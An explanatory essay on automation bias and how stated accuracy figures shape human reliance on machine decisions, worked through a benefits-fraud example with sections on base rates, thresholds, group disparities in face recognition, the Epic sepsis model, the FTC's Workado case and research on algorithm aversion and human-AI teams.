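# Automation bias and stated accuracy: why a high accuracy rate increases reliance on machine decisions

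## Accuracy, trust and automation bias: the terms and the question

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output and to neglect or discount other evidence. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying automated aids in aircraft cockpits. Software now routinely flags scans or payments, and a person has to agree or disagree. Often all that person knows about the software is its accuracy rate in some test. A high rate is a good reason to take the software seriously, but it may also lead people to stop examining the case itself and accept the software's remaining errors.

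Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office reviews, one at a time, claims that software has flagged for fraud. The vendor has told the staff that the software is 95% accurate. She can approve a flag, which stops the payment, or reject it so that the claimant is paid. How much weight should she give to the flag?

The 95% does not settle this, and counting shows why. Suppose that 1,000 claims come in and that 100 of them are fraudulent. (These are made-up numbers, and many other sets would also come to 95%.)

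| | Software flags the claim | Software does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Honest claims | 30 (false positives) | 870 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the software raised a flag. All the basic measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
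|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the system classifies correctly | (80 + 870) / 1,000 = 95% |
| Base rate (p) | Share of all cases that truly have the property the system looks for | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity (s) | Share of true cases that the system flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Specificity (t) | Share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged | 870 / 900 = 96.7% |
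| False positive rate (1 − t) | Share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags | 30 / 900 = 3.3% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 80 / 110 = 72.7% |

Only the positive predictive value describes the claims the caseworker sees, because she sees only flagged ones. About 73% of those flags are right. If she hears "95% accurate" and expects one bad flag in twenty, she underestimates the share of false flags by a factor of more than five. The false positive rate (3.3%) and the share of flags that are false (27.3%) are easy to confuse. Both are based on the same 30 claims, but the first is a share of the 900 honest claims and the second a share of the 110 flags. Most of the 95% comes from the 870 honest claims that the software did not flag, which she never opens. The positive predictive value also falls when fraud becomes rarer, even if the software's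 sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The vendor's 95% is a *stated accuracy*, the share of a system's outputs that were correct in a test, as reported to users. *Observed accuracy* is the share of correct outputs that users see, or are shown, in their own use of the system. The two can differ even if nobody lied. A caseworker who fully investigated every flag would observe 73%. One who approved every flag without investigating would learn very little about the system's accuracy, because a wrongly stopped payment looks just like a rightly stopped one until the claimant complains.

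### Trust and reliance

Whether the caseworker follows a flag depends partly on how much she trusts the software, but researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by counting how often people follow the system's output.

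To connect the two, Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. "This software is 95% accurate" is a belief. Trust is the attitude that forms from it, and what the caseworker does with the flag comes two steps after that. Trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that the effort of doing so outweighs the benefit. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about its source. A caseworker with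 110 flags and one afternoon may be in this position. So a survey in which staff report high trust is weak evidence of what they do, and a high approval rate is weak evidence of what they believe.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways. *Overreliance* means following the system when it is wrong and one's own judgement, or other available evidence, was right. *Underreliance* means rejecting the system's output when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. Lee and See describe a similar pair, misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

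People may err at least as often by following machines too little as by following them too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered quiz questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to get a right answer from the AI, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These rates have different denominators and come from a game, so the comparison is loose. The rate at which teams were misled also rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

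Studies count such errors in two main ways. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer, saw the machine's advice, and then had a chance to revise. The first answer is meant to record what the person would have done alone. Ten of the studies nevertheless used an older convention that treats any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even if the participant had already given the same wrong answer. Another ten used a convention that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which excludes those cases because nobody can tell whether the participant followed the advice or just happened to agree with it. The newer convention seems clearly better for measuring the effect of an accuracy figure, because the figure did not cause a mistake that the person would have made without the machine. However, it requires a first answer, and the caseworker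 sees the flag before she has formed any view of the claim. For her, the test has to be what the rest of the file would have shown.

*Appropriate reliance* is harder to define than its two opposites. By one standard, a person's trust should match what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, and they call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In the benefits office, a caseworker can meet the first standard without meeting the second. If she correctly believes that 73% of the flags are right, her trust is well calibrated, but she still doesn't know which 30 of the 110 to reject. An accuracy figure can help calibrate her trust, but it can't help her pick out the bad flags because it is the same for every claim.

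Raees and Papangelis conclude from the second standard that someone who follows every output of a very accurate system may perform well but is merely complying, and that this is not appropriate reliance. That seems too quick a judgment of the person. The caseworker gets 80 flags right if she approves all 110, and 30 right if she rejects them all. If she cannot tell good flags from bad, and the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, approving everything is the better policy, though it will produce 30 errors. Whether compliance is a fault depends on what checking could have revealed and how much effort it would have taken.

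### Automation bias, its errors, and complacency

Overreliance occurs in a particular case, while automation bias is a tendency that shows over many cases. This bias produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines roughly as follows in *Automation*, a report to NASA on her experiments with decision aids. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output, either without verifying it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

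The caseworker would make a commission error if she approved one of the 30 false flags when payslips in the file clear the claimant. She might never open the payslips, or she might read them and decide that the software must be right. These are different failures and probably need different remedies. The 20 frauds that the software missed could lead to omission errors, but in this office those errors would hardly be hers, since unflagged claims do not reach her. Whoever arranged the work decided in advance that nobody would check those claims.

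*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has seemed reliable. It concerns how much a person looks, while automation bias also covers how she weighs what she has seen. The boundary is blurred, and a caseworker who skips the payslips could be an example of either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on both, notes that researchers had typically considered them separately, and offers a single model to explain them. Neither term implies that a person decided to hand over responsibility. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that definitions from different disciplines agree that overreliance is typically unintentional.

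A careful person who weighs everything in the file will sometimes follow a wrong flag, so a wrong decision does not prove automation bias. One way to isolate the effect is to count how often people gave up a correct judgement for the machine's incorrect one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with computer advice, takes this method from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues. Another way is to compare people who have the machine with people who do the same task without it.

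### Where the research began

The worry about automation bias is older than the term. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate a plant because they regard the human operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

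Bainbridge gave two reasons why people struggle to monitor automated systems. The first is that attention lapses. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and she added that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. The second is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human has no clear basis for saying which decisions are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Her paper draws on other people's findings and industrial practice, so it gives reasons to expect the effect but does not measure its size.

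The measurements came from Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center and San Jose State University, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago. In one of the experiments in Skitka's report, eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that required a response. Some of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and for six others it gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. The remaining students had the same instruments but no aid, and they missed fewer of the six unannounced events than the students with the aid did.

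Skitka describes this aid as 94% reliable at announcing events and 94% reliable in the directives it gave. Both descriptions are fair, but the aid handled only 88 of the 100 events correctly. A machine's accuracy depends on what one counts, even in a laboratory where the experimenters plan every error.

### From the figure to the harm

The experiment shows that an aid can make people miss things. It does not show that a published percentage does so, since the instructions that Skitka reports contain no percentage, only a warning that the aid was not completely reliable. To get from a vendor's figure to a harm, several things have to happen in order:

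1. Someone states a high accuracy, and the people who use the system come to believe that it is usually right.
2. This belief raises their trust in it.
3. Because they trust it, they check less. They open fewer files, or they give less weight to evidence against the machine.
4. Errors that they would have caught now pass.
5. The system handles a great many cases, and the harm from each uncaught error adds up.

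In the benefits office, if the caseworker catches 20 of the 30 false flags, ten honest claimants in every 1,000 claims lose a payment. If she checks less and catches only five, 25 lose one. Over a million claims, 10,000 people would lose a payment in the first case and 25,000 in the second. General-purpose AI could spread errors further. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that when one model powers many applications, a fault in it can propagate to all of them.

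The sequence is a hypothesis, and any step could be wrong. People who hear "95%" might follow the machine no more often than people who hear "70%". They might trust it more but go on checking as before because their supervisor requires it. Less checking might do no damage if the checks were never good enough to catch the errors. A high figure might even help on balance, by persuading people who wrongly reject good advice to accept it. The evidence is also skewed towards novices, who had neither a professional's knowledge nor a professional's reasons to be careful. They were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review.

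Another possible explanation is time pressure, in which case the stated accuracy rate hardly matters. If the office allows the caseworker two minutes for each flag, she will approve most of them whatever she believes about the software, and telling her that 73% of the flags are actually correct would change very little.

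## What a stated accuracy figure measures and what it leaves out

To produce a figure like the vendor's 95%, someone has to choose test cases, decide the right answer for each, set the threshold at which the software raises a flag, count the successes and errors, and average them into one number. A different choice at any of these steps would often have produced a different percentage for the same software. The caseworker hears only the final number and can't tell from it which choices were made.

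### Test cases and right answers

Accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. It is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate sets the weights:

accuracy = p × s + (1 − p) × t

In the benefits office example, 10% of the claims in the vendor's test set were fraudulent. The software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96.7%, so its accuracy was 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.967 = 0.95. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would have been 88% accurate on a test set with 50% fraud and 96.5% accurate on one with 1% fraud. A buyer who prefers a 95% accurate product to an 88% accurate one may therefore be getting software that is no better at classifying claims, because the difference can come entirely from the test sets.

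The vendor should also test the software on claims it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, a good score may reflect memorised examples and be a poor guide to accuracy on new claims.

Someone then has to decide which of the test claims were fraudulent, and there is rarely a perfect source for this. If the vendor treats past investigations as the truth, any fraudulent claim that no investigator examined counts as honest. The test then scores flagging such a claim as an error and ignoring it as a success. The accuracy figure therefore partly measures how often the software agrees with past investigators.

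Medicine has the same difficulty. Researchers can define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in more than one way. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the condition, notes that how well a prediction model appears to perform depends strongly on the definition used and on the share of septic patients in the data.

Even in face recognition, where two photographs either show the same person or don't, the records used to score an algorithm can be wrong. Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests developers' face recognition algorithms. His *Face Recognition* (2026) discusses searches of 12 million police mugshots in which some people appear under two identities. When an algorithm correctly links photographs of such a person across the two identities, the test records a false match.

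### The threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. If the benefits office raises the threshold, the software flags fewer honest claimants and misses more frauds. If the office lowers it, the reverse happens. The middle row below is the example from the previous section, and the other two rows also use invented numbers.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged (of 100) | Honest claims flagged (of 900) | Total errors | Accuracy |
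|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 10 | 50 | 95% |
| Middle | 80 | 30 | 50 | 95% |
| Low | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90% |

The high and middle thresholds give the same accuracy, but at the high one the software misses twice as many frauds and wrongly flags a third as many honest people. Which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to stop an honest person's payment compared with paying a fraudulent claim. The office has to judge that, and it can't do so from the accuracy figure.

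NIST reports two error rates for face recognition, the miss rate and the false match rate. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, system owners usually set the threshold to meet a target for false alarms, either for security or to limit how many candidates human reviewers have to check. NIST also warns against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match, a mistake a reviewer might easily make on seeing "0.97" next to a face.

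A miss rate means little without the false match rate. The trade publication Biometric Update reports both for an algorithm from the company Iris ID. In one NIST test, the algorithm missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons. At a threshold that allowed more false matches, it would miss fewer genuine pairs.

Police investigators often search without a similarity threshold, so the software always returns the most similar faces in the database for a human to review. If the person they want isn't in the database, every face it returns is of the wrong person. NIST computes miss rates only from searches for people who are in the database, so a claim that the software "finds the right face 99% of the time" doesn't tell an investigator what it returns when the person is missing.

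Medical researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.85 is different from an accuracy of 85%, though the two are easily confused. Nobody can work out from an AUC alone how many false alarms a ward will get.

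### Counting successes and errors

Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent and a program never flags any claim. Out of 1,000 claims, it is right about the 990 honest ones and wrong about the 10 fraudulent ones, so its accuracy is 99%, its specificity is 100%, and its sensitivity is zero.

On the same 1,000 claims, the vendor's software catches eight of the ten frauds and wrongly flags 33 honest claims. Those 35 errors give it an accuracy of 96.5%, lower than the 99% for the program that flags no claims at all.

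This happens because accuracy treats a missed fraud and a wrongly stopped payment as equally bad, and because there are 99 honest claims for every fraud. It is therefore sensible to compare any accuracy figure with 1 − p, the score for doing nothing. In the original example, with 10% fraud, doing nothing scores 90%, the same as the low threshold in the table. At 95% accuracy, the vendor's software halves the number of errors, from 100 to 50. That is a real gain, though probably smaller than most people would expect from "95%".

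Rare cases also make sensitivity hard to measure. A test of 1,000 claims with 1% fraud contains ten frauds, so one chance detection or miss changes the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points but the accuracy by only a tenth of a point. The accuracy figure can therefore look very precise even when the test gives only a rough estimate of the share of frauds the system catches.

As with Skitka's cockpit aid, the result depends on what the tester counts. Sepsis software, for instance, repeatedly recalculates a patient's score during their stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate such models by patient, for example by using each patient's highest prediction. A patient whose score crosses the threshold twelve times then counts as a single result, even though the nurse may have had twelve alarms.

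### Averaging over groups

Overall accuracy is an average over everyone in the test, so it can stay high while the software does badly on one group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark for facial analysis and 86.2% of another. The software's error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to the Digital Government Hub's summary of the paper.

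An average can hide such a gap. In a test containing only these two groups, with those error rates, the software would be 97.5% accurate if lighter-skinned men made up 95% of the faces, but 82% accurate if the groups were equal in size.

Those products are now eight years old, and telling men from women is a different task from recognising a particular person. NIST has much more recent results for recognition. In its leaderboard guide, last updated in December 2025, NIST describes searches of a database of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. It compares error rates by sex and region of birth, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. A false alarm occurs when the software matches someone who is not in the database to someone who is. For one algorithm, the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. In another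 of NIST's examples, the rate was no more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The makeup of the database may explain some of the 200-fold difference. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. NIST says the rates therefore do not carry over to other databases. But the imbalance is only a little more than threefold, so it explains only a small part of the difference if false matches increase roughly in proportion to the number of similar faces.

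Error rates also differ when one photograph is compared with only one other, where database size has no effect. Grother shows results for one algorithm, on men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold that nominally allows about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate ranged from one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on the men's region of birth.

Better photographs would fix only some of this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend heavily on image quality, and underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people will increase them. But false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it usually can't adjust it for the person in the photograph. The owner could choose a stricter threshold to protect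 the worst-affected group, but the software would then miss more of the people it is supposed to find.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) evaluated the face search software that British police use with the Police National Database. At a lower setting, the false alarm rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office replied that a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess every potential match. It also said that it had bought a new algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. If that proves true in operation, large disparities depend on the algorithm and setting, and a buyer can address them by asking for error rates by group before signing the contract.

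### From the test to the place of use

Even when a test is careful and its results are properly broken down, the results describe only the cases tested. Users' own cases may differ, and the history of one widely used hospital tool shows how much.

Epic, which makes electronic health record software, built a model to warn hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. It reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies in which other researchers tested the model elsewhere, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* cites validations that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figure was therefore about right for some hospitals and badly wrong for others, and a hospital could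 not know whether the figure applied to it without checking. The outside studies also used three different alert thresholds, so their results for sensitivity and false alarms are hard to compare.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That looks like a considerable improvement, although the hospitals were different. The study also found a low positive predictive value and a heavy burden of alerts, because a model can rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms when the condition is uncommon. Performance again varied widely between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients, and notes that health systems commonly install such tools without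 doing so.

When asked how accurate face recognition is, Grother lists the conditions under which a search "will succeed 100% of the time". The user must have a recent leading algorithm, the database must contain a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the image must be free of manipulation and serious quality problems. He adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences.

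This answer is more useful than a percentage because a user can check most of the conditions. It also covers what can happen when they aren't met. Grother shows that comparisons with a tiny image, 32 pixels by 24, can give high similarity scores for different people. Very poor photographs can therefore cause false accusations as well as missed matches, which are fairly harmless.

An accuracy figure applies to one version of the software, so an old figure sometimes makes a system look worse than it is. In another of Grother's examples, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. In face recognition, a figure from 2014 is nearly useless for judging current software.

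### The Workado case

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting whether a text was written by a person or by AI. Workado advertised the tool as 98% or 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. The case centered on the gap between the tool's accuracy in tests and its accuracy in use.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind its tool nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Two students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. But Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that the tool also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

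The students' own test seems to have been sound within its scope. They kept the training data out of the test data, and their model card, Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, gives an accuracy of 98.2% for this model and labels the result "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. They also reported a best accuracy of 74.5% on a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic writing. The model detected only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts in that mix, compared with 99.7% on research abstracts.

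The 53.2% is a sensitivity, but the FTC called it an "accuracy rate" in its announcement of the case and quoted an official who said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is too harsh if applied to all texts. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the specificity must have been about 96%, so the tool would have wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts. A coin toss would have flagged about half of them. The complaint makes the coin-toss comparison only for AI-generated text. Even so, 74.5% is far below the 98% that Workado claimed.

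Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, lets it make claims about how well its detectors work only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, email its subscribers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order runs for at least 20 years.

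The order does not require Workado to show customers its evidence, so a customer who wants to see the evidence for a future accuracy figure will have to ask for it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence on the product's web pages, but the final order does not include it. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing, and it declined.

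### Questions to put to an accuracy figure

The test records that the order requires Workado to keep are a good guide to what a buyer should ask for. They include the reasons for choosing a particular measure, the sources and mix of the test data, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, the reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, and the counts of each kind of correct and incorrect result. The counts are the most valuable item because the benefits office can use them to calculate sensitivity and specificity, and then put its own base rate into the formula. Most of the questions below come from this list and the cases above.

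1. What is the percentage a share of: all cases, true cases, or flagged cases? What are the counts behind it?
2. Where did the test cases come from, and how many of them were true cases? Had the software seen any of them in training?
3. What would a program that never flags anyone have scored on the same test?
4. Who decided the right answers, and how often are those people or records wrong?
5. At what threshold did the tester obtain the figure, and will the software use that threshold here?
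6. How do the misses and the false alarms differ between the groups of people that the software will judge?
7. Has anyone without a stake in the result tested this version on cases like ours?
8. After installation, who will check a sample of the cases, including some that the software did not flag? If the office checks only the flagged claims, it will never find out how many frauds it is missing.

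## When it is reasonable to follow a machine that is usually right

Suppose a benefits office gets good answers to all of these questions, and the software turns out to be more accurate than the staff. If a caseworker reads a file and disagrees with the software, there is a strong case for acting on the software's answer. The first argument for doing so is arithmetical.

### Who is right in a disagreement

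When a person and a machine give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the machine's accuracy and h the person's accuracy on the same set of cases, and let b be the share of cases that both get right. The machine alone is right in a − b of all cases, and the person alone is right in h − b. Together these make up all the disagreements, so the share of disagreements in which the machine is right is

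(a − b) / (a + h − 2b)

This is more than half whenever a − b is greater than h − b, which means a is greater than h. Since b cancels out, the result holds even if the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes.

The size of the machine's advantage does depend on b. If the errors are independent, b = a × h. Take a machine that is 90% accurate and a person who is 75% accurate. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right on 675, only the machine is right on 225, only the person is right on 75, and both are wrong on 25. They disagree 300 times, and the machine is right in 75% of those disagreements. For the same person and other machines, again with independent errors:

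| Machine's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which the machine is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 97% |

A person who is right 75% of the time should back her own judgement against a machine that is right 60% of the time, even though that machine is "usually right". If the machine is right 90% of the time, it will be right in between 71% and 100% of their disagreements, depending on how much their errors overlap. The figure is 71% if the two never err on the same case, and 100% if the machine is right whenever she is. So even if she suspects that the machine shares her blind spots, she has no reason to prefer her own answer when they disagree.

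The comparison works only if a and h describe the same cases, and a stated accuracy may describe different ones. Suppose the caseworker judges 80% of claims correctly and the vendor states an accuracy of 95%. She may still do better by trusting herself, because she sees only the 110 flagged claims, and the software is right about 80 of them. If she is right about 88, her judgment is more accurate on these claims. She might, for instance, correctly clear 24 of the 30 honest claimants and wrongly clear 16 of the 80 fraudulent ones. She would then disagree with the software 40 times and be right 24 times.

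A good decision also depends on how bad each kind of error would be, not just on how likely it is. Suppose the flag is right in 75% of disagreements, and stopping an honest person's payment is more than three times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim. The caseworker should then pay when she disagrees with a flag, even though the claim is probably fraudulent.

### Statistical rules against expert judgement

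Since the 1920s, psychologists and sociologists have tested whether a is greater than h in practice by comparing simple statistical rules with experts, and the rules have done very well. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each man's case and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

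By 1954, when Meehl reviewed the field in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 studies had compared statistical predictions with those of experts. The statistical method matched or beat the experts in all of them, once later researchers had corrected one study that Meehl had scored for the experts. Grove's later meta-analysis covered 136 studies. The statistical method was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. "Clearly" here means a gap at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the statistical method used and more, and their training and experience made little or no difference.

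*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found statistical methods about 10% more accurate, on average, than clinical judgment. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

This evidence is unusually consistent, but it doesn't justify deferring to software just because it is marketed well. In nearly half of Grove's studies, the rule and the experts did about equally well, so the main argument for the rule there is that it costs less. The researchers also knew how each rule had performed on the same cases that the experts judged, whereas a benefits office may know only what the vendor chose to publish. Grove and Meehl harshly criticize professionals who assume that they are the exception but have never kept a record of their correct and incorrect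 judgments, and the same standard should apply to the software.

### Do people follow good algorithms too little?

There is good evidence that many people overrule algorithms that are better than they are, and lose accuracy as a result. In one of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well MBA students had done. They chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed on 15 students, some saw how they had performed themselves, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

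People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts in this task were much better than people's, with a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes compared with 0.16. The same thing happened in the other three studies that varied what people saw, including two in which human forecasts had almost twice the model's error. Across all five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that varied what people saw, but seeing the larger human errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of them.

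Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people who had seen no errors preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

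The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen the model's performance preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start out fairly favourable towards algorithms and turn against them when they see mistakes. This matters for stated accuracy because people who read a percentage in a brochure learn that mistakes happen without seeing any. Neither paper varied the percentage itself, but later experiments on predicting speed-dating outcomes did.

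However, people can prefer algorithms without relying on them too much. Research on advice suggests that people should usually move about 50% of the way towards the estimate of one randomly chosen person. Logg's participants moved only 45% of the way towards an average of 415 people's guesses, which deserved much more weight. Seventy professionals who worked in US national security discounted advice from every source even more heavily, which made their forecasts less accurate.

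*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and the decision doesn't call for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer humans. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says people tend to favour AI for fraud detection. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) notes that patients often prefer a human doctor even when AI identifies skin cancer more accurately. A high accuracy figure may therefore sway a fraud investigator more than a patient. Whether a preference is too strong or too weak depends on how good the AI is.

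### Person and machine together

Many offices show a person the machine's output and let her decide, hoping that the two together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

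When people were better than the AI, the two working together beat both, outperforming the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with two tasks that used the same experimental design.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
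| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The disagreement formula helps to explain these results. If errors were independent and people changed nothing when the AI agreed with them, they must have settled about 60% of disagreements correctly in the hotel task, where always following the AI would have settled 69% correctly. In the bird task, they must have settled about 86% correctly, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, people who are bad at a task have the most reason to defer to the AI but are also the worst at choosing when to defer.

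Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code the studies. Almost none of the 420 papers were in the earlier analysis, but the pattern is the same. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were also small.

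Both analyses set a slightly harsh standard, because they pick the better performer after the results are in, while an office has to choose beforehand. Results also varied enormously between experiments. Still, when good evidence shows that a machine is better at a yes-or-no decision, letting people overrule it whenever they like will probably reduce accuracy. Other ways of combining independent judgements may do better.

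### Evidence about the case at hand

An accuracy rate describes a class of cases, and a fact about one case can take it out of that class. The standard example comes from Meehl. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight. If somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg, it would be silly to stick with the 90%.

Some professionals go further and say that statistics never apply to the individual in front of them. Grove and Meehl ask them to imagine a patient who wants to know an operation's success and death rates. She would not be satisfied if the doctor replied that she is unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic. Grove and Meehl accept, though, that choosing which statistic to use is difficult, because every patient belongs to many classes at once and the rate of suicide or recovery differs between them.

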